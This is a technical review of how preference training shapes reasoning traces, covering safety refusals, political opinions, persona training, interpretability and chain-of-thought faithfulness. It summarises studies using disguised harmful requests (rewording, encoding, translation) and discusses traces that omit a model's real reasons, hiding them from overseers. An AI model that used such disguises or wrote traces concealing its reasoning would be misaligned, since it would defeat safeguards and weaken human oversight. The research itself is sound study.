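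Jang and colleagues require 16 successes out of 16, which protects much better against lucky shortcuts, since a method that works one time in five would almost never pass. But a direct answer that is right 95% of the time still passes 44% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time passes 19% of the time. A developer who wants shorter maths traces could apply the same test by sampling many solutions under a tight token limit and many under a loose one, and preferring short traces only for problems where the two success rates match.

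## Experiments on reasoning about safety, values and character

For reasoning about safety, values and character, someone has to decide what a trace should consider, and the preference label records that decision. A program can't determine whether a model refused a request for a good reason, or which side of a political question it should favour, the way it can check the answer to a maths problem or run a database query.

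### Adding reasons to refusals

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, suspected that chat models refuse harmful requests based on how they look, so disguised requests get through. To test this, they identified the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that best separated right from wrong answers to commonsense questions, and switched off the top 10% in the first 11 layers. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on these questions fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, but 99.6% of its responses in the safety test were still safe. The model evidently doesn't need those heads to refuse openly harmful requests. The test doesn't show whether it needs them to refuse disguised ones, because the harmful prompts came from standard collections and had no added disguise.

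Their remedy begins with SFT on 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. Each already had an answer, and GPT-4o wrote first-person reasoning to connect the two. For a harmful request, the reasoning had to identify what was harmful, explain why the model should refuse and lead to the given refusal. For a harmless one, it had to explain why the request was safe before working towards the answer. Special markers separate the reasoning from the final answer.

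GPT-4o wrote each trace to reach a predetermined conclusion, so the traces are after-the-fact justifications. They give the model plausible reasons for each refusal, but nobody compared those reasons with the case for helping.

### Separate losses for the reasoning and the answer

In about 15% of the failures that remained after this SFT, sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning led to a safe one. Ordinary DPO compares whole responses, so Hu and colleagues built a version that treats the reasoning and the answer separately.

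The model writes five responses to each of a set of disguised harmful requests. GPT-4o scores the harmfulness of the whole response, the reasoning alone and the answer alone, each from 0 to 1. Two responses form a pair if their whole-response scores differ by more than 0.5. Let d<sub>r</sub> be the chosen reasoning's score minus the rejected reasoning's, and d<sub>a</sub> the same difference for the answers. The loss is

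$$\mathcal{L} = w_r\,\mathcal{L}_r + w_a\,\mathcal{L}_a, \qquad w_r = \frac{d_r}{d_r + d_a}, \qquad w_a = \frac{d_a}{d_r + d_a}$$

where L<sub>r</sub> is a DPO loss over the reasoning tokens only and L<sub>a</sub> is one over the answer tokens only. Suppose the chosen and rejected reasoning score 0.2 and 0.8, and the answers score 0.1 and 0.3. The differences are −0.6 and −0.2, so the reasoning gets a weight of 0.75 and the answer 0.25. Hu and colleagues also multiply both weights by 0.2 to keep training stable.

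Splitting the loss matters even if the two weights are equal. Ordinary DPO adds the reasoning and the answer into one margin. If the reasoning contributes 4 and the answer contributes 0, the gradient weight on every token drops to 0.018, and training nearly stops before the model has learned to prefer the safe answer. With separate losses, the answer's own margin is 0, so its gradient weight stays at 0.5 before multiplication by w<sub>a</sub>.

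The formula behaves oddly on some of the mixed cases that motivated it. For example, if the chosen response has slightly more harmful reasoning but a much safer answer, with differences of 0.1 and −0.6, the weights are −0.2 for the reasoning and 1.2 for the answer. The negative weight correctly reverses the preference between the two pieces of reasoning, but the training updates no longer shrink as the model learns the reversed preference.

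The scores are a weaker point. When Hu and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.91 for answers but only 0.58 for reasoning, so the scores that set the reasoning weight are the least stable. The judge also measures harmfulness, not soundness, so a trace that gives a silly reason for refusing can score as well as one that gives a good reason.

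### Safety and accuracy

The safety test used requests from 44 harmful categories, first undisguised and then disguised in 20 ways, through rewording, persuasion, encoding or translation. Each cell in the table gives the average share of requests that drew a harmful response, followed by accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
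|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, plain refusals | 26.0%; 43.8% | 11.3%; 52.0% | 9.2%; 60.5% | 30.2%; 48.3% |
| SFT, reasoned refusals | 7.6%; 44.1% | 7.6%; 51.6% | 5.4%; 58.9% | 6.6%; 55.4% |
| Plain refusals, then DPO | 9.1%; 41.5% | 1.0%; 50.6% | 1.0%; 58.0% | 3.8%; 41.5% |
| Reasoned refusals, then weighted DPO | 3.4%; 45.2% | 0.6%; 48.5% | 0.8%; 58.3% | 0.9%; 54.7% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that the reasoning helped, because their datasets differ mainly in whether the answers come with reasons. But the examples with reasons also train the model to decide whether a request is harmful before answering, and that step alone might account for the gain, regardless of the quality of the reasons.

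The last two rows don't show the effect of the weighting alone, since the two methods started from different models and used different preference data. DPO's MMLU accuracy and its spread across subjects are identical for Llama-2 and Mistral to two decimal places. One entry may be a copying error, so Mistral's apparent loss of seven points under DPO is doubtful.

A fairer comparison is between two versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same pairs, one with each loss. Ordinary DPO let through 1.83% of the requests and weighted DPO 0.81%, with MMLU scores of 57.7% and 58.3%. About four fifths of the safety gap came from the encoded requests. On the rest, the rates were roughly 1.2% and 1.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reasoned SFT and preference training in general, and the separate weights added little except on encoded requests.

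Hu and colleagues also tried prompts meant to make the 3-billion-parameter model skip its reasoning. The rate of harmful responses rose only from 0.58% to 0.76%. They rightly count this as robustness, but it also suggests that the trained model can refuse without writing down any reasons.

Neither benchmark measures how often the models refuse harmless requests. All the prompts used to build the preference pairs were harmful, and MMLU contains few questions that a cautious model might refuse. A model that refused too many harmless requests could therefore do well on both. The benchmarks did show a tradeoff from stronger training. Doubling the 3-billion-parameter model's learning rate cut harmful responses from 1.85% to 0.58% but lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.2 points.

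### Reasoning written for fixed opinions

The developer can't use harm to decide which trace should win when the traces express political or religious opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions that the majorities of two groups of Americans answered differently. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They trained on half the questions, each in 25 reworded versions, and held out the other half.

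Each DPO pair contained both groups' majority answers. Liu and colleagues varied the share of pairs in which the first group's answer was chosen, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Every dataset contained the same texts and only the labels changed, so differences between the trained models can't come from training on different arguments.

In one version of the experiment, each answer came with reasoning written by GPT-5.4. The model received the question, the options and the answer it had to support, then wrote 60 to 120 words in the first person. It was not allowed to restate the question, name the option or open with "I think". The instructions were the same for both groups, which removes several ways that style could reveal whose opinion a trace supports.

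For each of the three pairs of groups, Liu and colleagues then compared the two groups' traces on length and use of 28 hedging expressions, such as "perhaps", "tends" and "to some extent". In all three pairs, the averages were close relative to the variation among individual traces.

That standard is too lenient for DPO. Suppose one group's traces are three words longer on average, and lengths within each group have a standard deviation of ten words. The longer trace would then belong to that group in about 58% of pairs. DPO can magnify a gap this small, as it did in the dialogue experiment by Park and colleagues. A stricter check would compare the two traces within each pair and measure how well a classifier can predict the group from length and hedging alone.

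Counting words also misses differences in anger, personal anecdotes or appeals to family. Some of these differences are part of the values themselves, so a developer has to decide which to equalise. Liu and colleagues scored the model on which option it picked, which reduces the risk of mistaking style for values. A model that adopted one group's phrasing but kept its old opinions would not score higher.

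### What SFT, DPO and GRPO did to the opinions

The study also included Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The model writes eight responses to a question, a rule scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. Here the rule rewarded responses that agreed with the answer of one group, picked at random with probability proportional to its share of the mixture.

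Liu and colleagues call an imbalance amplified if the model chooses the majority view more often than that view appears in the training data. For example, if 70% of labels favour one group and the model chooses that group's view on 85% of questions, it has amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points. The figures below are for models that answered without reasoning, averaged over three models, the three pairs of groups and eight mixtures. The largest possible value is 25.

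| Training | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

A negative figure means the model's opinions were more balanced than the data. Its opinions still shifted towards the majority view on questions outside the training set, but by less.

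Part of the amplification comes from scoring only the model's most probable answer. A model that has learned a 70/30 split exactly will still give the 70% answer every time. When Liu and colleagues scored the full probabilities instead, the amplification shrank, especially for SFT, but did not disappear.

DPO adds a sharpening of its own, which follows from the loss. If a share p of the labels favour one answer, the best margin satisfies σ(m) = p. Relative to the reference model, the odds of that answer then change by a factor of

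$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With p at 0.7 and beta at 0.1, the value used in the study, the factor is about 4,800. If training runs to its optimum, a moderate majority in the labels therefore becomes a near certainty in the model.

The same formula predicts that DPO will have trouble removing a model's existing opinion. With evenly split labels, the factor is one, so the best policy keeps the reference model's preference. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern in models that had already learned to favour one party. A second round of SFT brought every model to equal agreement with both parties at some mixture between 40% and 60%. Balanced DPO data left the models close to where they started, and the more partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing labels. When DPO and then GRPO followed SFT, 4 of 11 Llama models and 8 of 11 OLMo models did not reach equality at any mixture.

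Training and testing with reasoning reduced the amplification. Agreement then rose roughly in line with the mixture, and by less for the two sequences that ended with DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models were already so confident after writing a trace that DPO could sharpen their answers only a little. The traces may also give DPO another way to lower the loss. Without reasoning, the whole difference in log-ratios, about 8.5 in the example above, must come from a few answer tokens. With two traces of 100 tokens, it can come from an average change of about 0.04 per token. Most of that change can be in wording, with little effect on which option the model chooses. Counting each group's typical phrases in the trained models' traces would help test this.

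Matching visible wording may not be enough. Liu and colleagues had their opinionated models answer 5,000 ordinary questions from each of three task datasets, including maths problems, then used SFT to train smaller models on the answers. The smaller models' opinions shifted towards their teachers', although the data contained no explicit opinion questions. A model that rewrites traces to even out their style could therefore add its own preferences. If one model writes both traces in every pair, those preferences are less likely to correlate with the label.

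### Pairs built from a written character

Character training aims to shape a model's voice as well as its values. *Open Character Training* (Maiya et al., 2025) presents an open recipe and applies it to three chat models and eleven personas, including humorous, caring and malevolent ones. Each persona begins as a constitution, a short list of first-person statements about how the assistant thinks and behaves. A teacher model that is given the constitution writes the chosen responses in character, while the model being trained produces the rejected responses by answering the same prompts without the constitution. After DPO, a round of SFT trains the model on text in which it reflects on its character and converses with itself.

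The robustness tests used prompts designed to make the model drop its persona. The trained models stayed in character better than models given the persona through a system prompt or through steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations. The trained models' responses were also more coherent and realistic, and their scores on general benchmarks changed little.

These pairs contain ordinary replies without separate reasoning traces, so the results concern how the model talks to users. The two replies in each pair also come from different writers, so any habit of the teacher's predicts which reply is preferred, even if the habit isn't part of the persona. The eleven personas partly control for this. Changes shared by all eleven versions of a model probably come from the teacher or the training process, while changes specific to one version probably come from its constitution.

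### Two refusals with different reasons

Suppose a user asks for help secretly reading a flatmate's messages. Both traces below lead to the same reply, "I can't help with that, but I can help you plan a conversation with your flatmate."

| Cites a rule | Weighs the harm |
|---|---|
| The user wants to read a flatmate's messages in secret. The guidelines forbid helping anyone get into another person's private accounts. This request asks for exactly that, and no listed exception covers it. I should decline and suggest a conversation. | The user wants to read a flatmate's messages in secret. Doing so would expose what the flatmate had told friends privately. That would hurt several people, and nobody's safety depends on reading them. I should decline and suggest a conversation. |

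A developer who wants the model to think about consequences would label the second trace as chosen. Each trace has 40 words in four sentences, and each gives one reason and checks for an exception. Some accidental differences remain. The second trace says "would" twice and the first never does, and only the second mentions friends or anyone being hurt. Over a whole dataset, the author needs to equalise:

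- length, layout and the number of steps
- hedging, conditional verbs and expressions of certainty
- warmth, and words for people and feelings
- the facts that each trace notices, and whether it looks for exceptions
- how good the argument is, since a careful account of harm beside a careless use of a rule would teach care
- whether the decision comes before or after the reason
- the final reply, including any alternative it offers
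- the model that wrote the trace and the instructions it received

Some of these can't match in every pair, because a trace about harm will usually mention the people harmed. They can still balance across the dataset if some rule-based traces explain whom the rule protects and some harm-based traces are dry and impersonal. The dataset can also include ties, such as two harm-based traces that differ in tone, with the preferred one chosen at random.

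Training on pairs like this one may make a model refuse less often. This happened in the refusal experiments by Razin and colleagues, where most of the training pairs consisted of two refusals. A developer should therefore track the refusal rate and consider adding a log-likelihood term for the chosen response. Hu and colleagues' method would discard the pair, since a judge of harmfulness should score both responses near zero. The dataset also needs requests that the model should grant after weighing the harm. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse after any mention of harm.

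### Testing for the reason

A developer can't tell from the flatmate request which reason a model has learned, because both lead to a refusal. The developer needs requests where following the rule and avoiding the harm require different responses.

| Request | Follows the rule | Weighs the harm | Learned only the phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a flatmate's messages in secret | refuses | refuses | as before training |
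| Log in and read the messages aloud to the flatmate, who has broken her glasses and asked for this | refuses | helps | as before training |
| Put a flatmate's secret, which the user already knows, into a wedding speech | helps | refuses | as before training |

In the second row, the rule as written forbids access to another person's account, but the flatmate has agreed. In the third, the speech would reveal something told in confidence, even though nobody needs access to an account. If the trained model talks about harm in every trace but makes the same decisions as before, it has learned only the phrasing. It has learned something about the reason if its decisions shift towards the third column.

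The test needs many requests of this kind on subjects the training pairs don't cover, such as money, medicine and work. It also needs the starting model's decisions for comparison, because that model may already weigh harm.

As a further check, the developer can train a second copy with every label reversed. The two copies should move in opposite directions on requests where following the rule and avoiding harm lead to different decisions. If both start refusing more, or both start refusing less, the cause is probably the training itself and not the preferred reason. The developer can also apply the crossed test from earlier, comparing dry traces about harm with warm traces about rules, to see whether the implicit rewards depend on the reason or the tone. Even a model that passes all these checks might reach its decision before it writes the trace, and detecting that requires a different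 kind of measurement.

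## Measurements of whether the reasoning changed or only its wording

After training on pairs like the flatmate refusals, a model might write about harm in every trace and still make the same decisions as before. Benchmark scores can't reveal this, nor can a judge who reads the finished traces. Some researchers instead measure activations (the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text), while others interrupt or edit a trace to see whether the decision changes.

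### What DPO changed inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, less toxic. They first located toxicity inside the model with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations. The probe, fitted to 561,808 online comments, distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations.

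Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by how strongly it fires and adds the result to a running total that passes from layer to layer. The neurons whose vectors were closest in direction to the probe promoted insults and swear words.

DPO cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The model's weights barely changed, including those of the toxic neurons. These neurons fired less because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, away from the values that trigger them. Making the neurons easier to trigger returned toxicity to its original level. The researchers concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removed it.

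Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) challenged part of this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They used activation patching, copying the DPO model's average activations for selected neurons into the original model. Patching the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity reproduced 23.9% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the effect therefore came from elsewhere, even in GPT-2 medium, the model used in the earlier study.

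After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons pushed less towards toxicity, and the rest pushed more. Patching only the first group reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the group includes every neuron that moved in the helpful direction and none that moved the other way. But it shows that a few toxic neurons can't explain the result. The weights again barely changed, so the claim that DPO doesn't remove the model's ability to produce toxic text still holds, but the explanation of how DPO bypasses that ability has changed.

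Neither study used reasoning traces, and toxicity is largely a matter of word choice. But both show that a model can stop writing something while keeping most of what produced it. A model trained to stop citing rules could likewise still use them to make decisions.

### Style features and alignment features

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, studied which kinds of features preference training uses. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Each direction is a feature, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as code comments or flattery. A language model used descriptions of the features to classify some as style features, which covered formatting and punctuation, and others as alignment features, which covered ethics, safety and honesty.

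The team froze two Gemma 2 chat models and trained a small adapter that could turn features up or down at one layer. They trained the adapter on UltraFeedback pairs, using the SimPO loss rather than the DPO loss. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the share of active features related to style rose from 19% to about 50%, while the share related to alignment fell from 23% to 13%. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the style share rose from 12% to 42% and the alignment share fell from 19% to 9%.

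To see which changes mattered, they cancelled the adapter's effect on one group of features at a time and measured the preference loss.

| | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Changes to alignment features cancelled | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Changes to style features cancelled | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both cancelled | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Cancelling the style changes did about 37 times as much damage per feature as cancelling the alignment changes in the smaller model, and nearly 6 times as much in the larger one. In the larger model, though, more than half of the adapter's improvement remained after both groups were cancelled, so most of what it learned belonged to neither. "Alignment" here covers only a few moral topics, not content in general.

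A bigger problem is that the adapter ruined the models. The larger model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.7% to zero, while a version trained with ordinary SimPO scored 77.8%. The adapter evidently learned something different from what ordinary preference training teaches. The experiment shows that changing style is an easy way to lower a preference loss, but it doesn't show how much of DPO's effect on a working model comes from style.

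The fixed dictionary also can't reveal features that training creates. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) instead trains new autoencoders on models after preference training, and uses probes to find the layer that best separates preferred from dispreferred responses.

### Resampling a trace from successive prefixes

A different method uses only the model's text. Researchers cut a trace after its first sentence, have the model finish it ten times, and record the decisions. They repeat this after the second sentence, the third, and so on. If half of the continuations refuse after the first sentence and all of them refuse after the fourth, the decision became fixed somewhere between those two points.

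In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) first tested whether the trace affects the answer. Four open reasoning models each wrote five traces for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, then five answers from each trace. A judge scored how fully each answer complied, from 0 to 1. If compliance were already determined before the trace was written, answers from the same trace would vary about as much as answers from different traces.

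Refusals varied much less among answers that shared a trace than across all the answers. For some requests, the standard deviation was about 0.5 across all the answers and almost zero within each trace. Small groups would slightly reduce the standard deviation within a trace even if the traces had no effect, but only by about 12% when outcomes split evenly. Random sampling determines which trace the model writes, so the comparison works like a randomised trial and shows that the trace affects whether the model refuses.

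For the prefix test, the team selected requests where different traces led to different decisions and resampled 32 of them for each of two models. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate a larger one's traces, the decision was often settled after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason about safety policies, the decision settled gradually. This selection excludes requests that a model always refuses or always answers, so the test doesn't show how often decisions settle early in general.

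For a request about identity theft, all 15 continuations of traces that opened with "someone is asking me how to" were refusals, while traces that opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" led to an average compliance score of 0.98. Neither opening gives a reason for or against helping, so a phrase can affect a decision without being part of an argument. Preference pairs that favour one opening could therefore change how often a model refuses, even if the labeller only cared about tone.

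*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tests how much the trace influences the action by combining the prompt from one decision with the start of a trace transplanted from another, where the model had chosen a different action. Across 396 of these mismatched pairs, the model gave the action from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and the action from the original prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. This held even when the transplant contained just the first tenth of the trace. But a transplanted trace can also carry facts about the other situation, and the model may be responding to those rather than to the argument.

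### When a decision settles in a game

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) cites earlier work as showing that a reasoning model's decision is fixed early and that the remaining text has little influence on it. The paper's own results are mostly evidence against this.

Researchers had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play 250 games of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. After each sentence of a trace, they stopped the model, asked which action it would take or what strategy the opponent was using, and recorded the probability of each possible answer. These forced answers show how the model would respond if it stopped reasoning at that point, whereas resampling shows what answer it would reach if it continued.

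| Opponent | Point in the trace where the belief about the opponent settles (median) | Probability of the best action, before and after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 29% | 0.34 → 0.94 |
| Always cooperates | 40% | 0.27 → 0.83 |
| Plays at random | 67% | 0.32 → 0.87 |
| Cooperates until the model defects once | 82% | 0.41 → 0.88 |
| Copies the model's last move | 88% | 0.71 → 0.35 |

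The choice of action settled even later, at a median of 98% of the way through the trace. That figure may exaggerate the delay, because it appears to count any departure from the final probability. In one round that the paper describes in detail, the model switched to defection soon after the midpoint and stayed there. The reasoning still changed the decision, sometimes for the worse. Against the opponent that copies its moves, the model became less likely to cooperate, even though cooperating was the right choice. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying this opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the trace.

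Both this model and the Llama model that often settled refusals in one sentence learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so imitating a teacher's traces doesn't by itself make the rest of a trace irrelevant. The task probably matters, since identifying an opponent requires going through the history, while a model can recognise many harmful requests immediately.

The team also translated activations into the words they made more likely. Words such as "exploit" appeared in this readout 605 tokens before the model first wrote one in a trace. In about 70% of rounds, words about punishment appeared in the readout but never in the trace. The results show that the trace leaves things out, but the team didn't alter these activations and so can't tell whether the unwritten concepts changed the action.

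### Training the reasoning to drive the answer

Researchers call a trace faithful if the stated reasoning produces the answer. The simplest tests alter the trace and check whether the answer changes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), for example, replaces the whole trace with an ellipsis or inserts a mistake that implies the opposite answer.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, used a fuller version called causal mediation analysis. Take the question "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" and a variant that asks about Neptune, each with its own reasoning. Let A(x, r) be the model's accuracy when it sees question x and reasoning r, with 0 marking the original and 1 the variant. Then

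$$\text{direct effect} = A(x_0, r_0) - A(x_1, r_0), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = A(x_0, r_0) - A(x_0, r_1)$$

A large indirect effect means that changing only the reasoning changes the answer. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given altered reasoning. On maths problems, it often corrected the altered steps. These corrections look unfaithful on this measure, but a careful reasoner should make them.

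Paul and colleagues' method, FRODO, uses two small models. DPO trains the first to prefer correct reasoning to reasoning that is irrelevant or supports another answer. The second reads the reasoning and answers, and its loss includes a term that rewards giving the wrong answer when the reasoning supports it. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the indirect effect was 32.2 with ordinary fine-tuning, 39.9 with FRODO, and 34.6 with FRODO without that term. DPO didn't cause this gain, because the test used reasoning written by GPT-4 instead of by the model that DPO had trained. Removing DPO did lower accuracy by about two points. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture the model's real internal process.

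In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) criticise FRODO for needing people to filter its data. LIFT replaces one reasoning step with an irrelevant fact, lets the model continue, and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer drops. It then trains the model on continuations where the drop was large, using weighted fine-tuning rather than preference pairs. On GSM8K, the average drop rose from 0.58 to 1.33 for Qwen3-8B and from 1.16 to 1.71 for Mistral-7B.

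LIFT trains on continuations that an irrelevant fact has derailed, so part of this gain may just be a greater tendency to go off course. A test that deletes steps without adding false ones also showed gains, which is more reassuring. The paper reports no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral's score on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%, and the error ranges don't overlap.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) avoids some of the ambiguity by using tasks where a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into the answer. In one task, the model marks each item of a chemistry rubric true or false and then adds up the score. If someone flips an item, only one new score is correct. The paper's strict measure counts a case as faithful only if the model's answer follows from its own steps and its new answer follows from the edited ones. On a code task, Qwen3-235B's answers followed from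 its own steps in 74% of cases, but only 16% passed the strict test. The model can work out the result from the code itself, without the trace.

The team then used preference optimisation to train Qwen3-8B to follow edited steps. On the chemistry task, strict faithfulness rose from 0.52 to 0.73. On a fact-checking task, accuracy rose from 63% to 92% but strict faithfulness went from 0.31 to 0.29, so the verdicts became much more accurate without depending more on the checklist. The checklists were short and the model's long reasoning was switched off, so the result may not carry over to long traces.

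Text edits may also miss influences that a model doesn't write down. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore applies a text-editing test and an internal intervention to the same items and measures how much their results differ.

### What an overseer can learn from a trace

Suppose that, before preference training, a model mentions harm in 60% of the refusals that harm actually causes and in 20% of its other refusals. A mention of harm then triples the odds that harm was the cause. Now suppose that after DPO trains the model to prefer traces about harm, it mentions harm in 95% of both kinds of refusal. The traces look more thoughtful, but a mention of harm no longer helps an overseer tell the two kinds apart. The preferred style of explanation is evidence about the training data, and an intervention is needed to show whether it affects the decision.

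For the flatmate request, a developer could cut the model's trace just before the decision, change the sentence about harm to say that the flatmate has agreed, and resample the ending many times. Two control edits would help, one that rewords the sentence about harm in a colder tone and one that makes an equally long change to an unimportant detail. If the model starts helping after the edit about agreement but not after the controls, the stated harm affects its decision. Running the same edits on the model from before DPO shows whether DPO strengthened that link or only made the model mention harm more often.

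The edited sentence contradicts the request if the user wanted to read the messages in secret. A model that notices this and still refuses may be reasoning well, so the developer has to read the continuations as well as count the refusals. A model may also refuse for a reason it never writes down. For instance, Hu and colleagues' safety-trained models still refused almost as often when prompts discouraged them from reasoning. If none of the edits changes the decision, an overseer shouldn't treat the trace's account of harm as the reason for the refusal.

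## What published training recipes show

Developers who build a reasoning model from scratch use DPO as one of several training stages. Some publish the whole recipe with scores before and after each stage, so readers can see how much DPO adds to a model that has already learned to write long traces.

### Where DPO fits in a recipe

Most recipes begin with SFT on long traces and end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes new traces and a program checks the answers. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes this sequence as dominant and DPO as an optional stage between the two. Several well-known models don't use DPO. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 alternated two rounds of SFT with two of reinforcement learning, and Qwen3 followed a similar plan. The model in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) went straight from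 SFT to reinforcement learning. DPO isn't among the methods that Li and colleagues list as recurring across six documented reasoning models, although one of the six, Kimi k1.5, used it to shorten traces.

Two recipes from late 2024 are the main precedents. In Tülu 3, DPO came between SFT and RLVR. Its GPT-4o-judged pairs came from a pool of 22 models, according to slides in the RLHF Book's *from research to practice*. For Phi-4, Microsoft used much narrower pairs. It searched solutions for pivotal tokens, single tokens that sharply changed the chance of reaching a correct answer. It then paired a token that raised the chance with one that lowered it. Both tokens follow the same text, so the pair leaves little room for differences in style.

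In 2025, Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with SFT and DPO on reasoning traces, without reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) then settled on a very similar DPO method for Olmo 3 Think, as a team member recounts in Interconnects' *Olmo 3*.

### How Ai2 built the pairs for Olmo 3 Think

*Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually full account of DPO on long traces. Ai2 trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, starting with SFT on about 2.3 million examples. Further SFT on traces from Qwen3 32B lowered a 7B development model's average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, with declines on every one. When Ai2 instead paired the same kind of trace with a worse one from Qwen3 0.6B and used DPO, the average rose to 72.9.

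Ai2 suspects that the Qwen3 traces were weaker than the ones in its SFT data. That is possible, but Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on these benchmarks, far above the student. The size of the updates could also matter. Ai2's main SFT stage for the 7B model used a learning rate 625 times that of its DPO stage. If the extra SFT used a similar rate, it may have disrupted the model more than DPO did.

The label depends only on which model generated the trace, and the 32B model's trace is always the chosen one. Ai2 filtered the chosen traces by topic and removed those that mentioned another developer's model. It left the rejected traces unfiltered because it thought their errors might provide a useful contrast. It also removed prompts that overlapped with its benchmarks. Experiments with long traces take a lot of compute, so Ai2 first compared prompt mixes using responses without traces, then generated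 traces for the three best mixes.

The loss was length-normalised DPO with a beta of 5, equivalent to 0.001 in ordinary DPO for two traces of 5,000 tokens. This ties the model only very loosely to its reference model, but the learning rate was tiny, at 8 × 10<sup>−8</sup> for the 7B model, and training made only one pass through 150,000 pairs (200,000 for the 32B model). The 32B run limited sequences to about 8,000 tokens, so DPO couldn't compare complete traces as long as those in the later reinforcement learning stage, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

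### Scores after each stage

The table follows the 32B model. Ai2 first released it after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued to 2,300 steps and called the result Olmo 3.1.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
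| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO produced most of the gain in programming but made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions. The size of that drop is uncertain because a second table in the report gives the IFEval scores as 83.7 and 82.3. The 7B model also lost 2 points on IFEval, and it lost 2 on MATH while gaining 5.1 on AIME 2025 and 7.3 on LiveCodeBench.

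The last row is the most relevant to style. DPO raised the chat score by 9.5 points, and longer reinforcement learning removed the entire gain. A judge model awards this score, so DPO probably taught, in part, a manner of answering that the later training didn't preserve. Ai2's scoring code deletes the trace before grading, so none of these scores directly measures how the reasoning changed.

### DPO and reinforcement learning from the same start

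Ai2 also ran an ablation, leaving out the DPO stage to see what it contributes. It trained the 7B model with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, once starting from the SFT model and once from the DPO model.

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
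| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Each figure comes from a single evaluation run. Ai2 measured how much scores vary across repeated evaluations, and combining its figures gives a standard deviation of about 0.2 points for the average. The 2.2-point advantage from including DPO is therefore much too large to be evaluation noise. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs, which nobody can estimate from one run per row.

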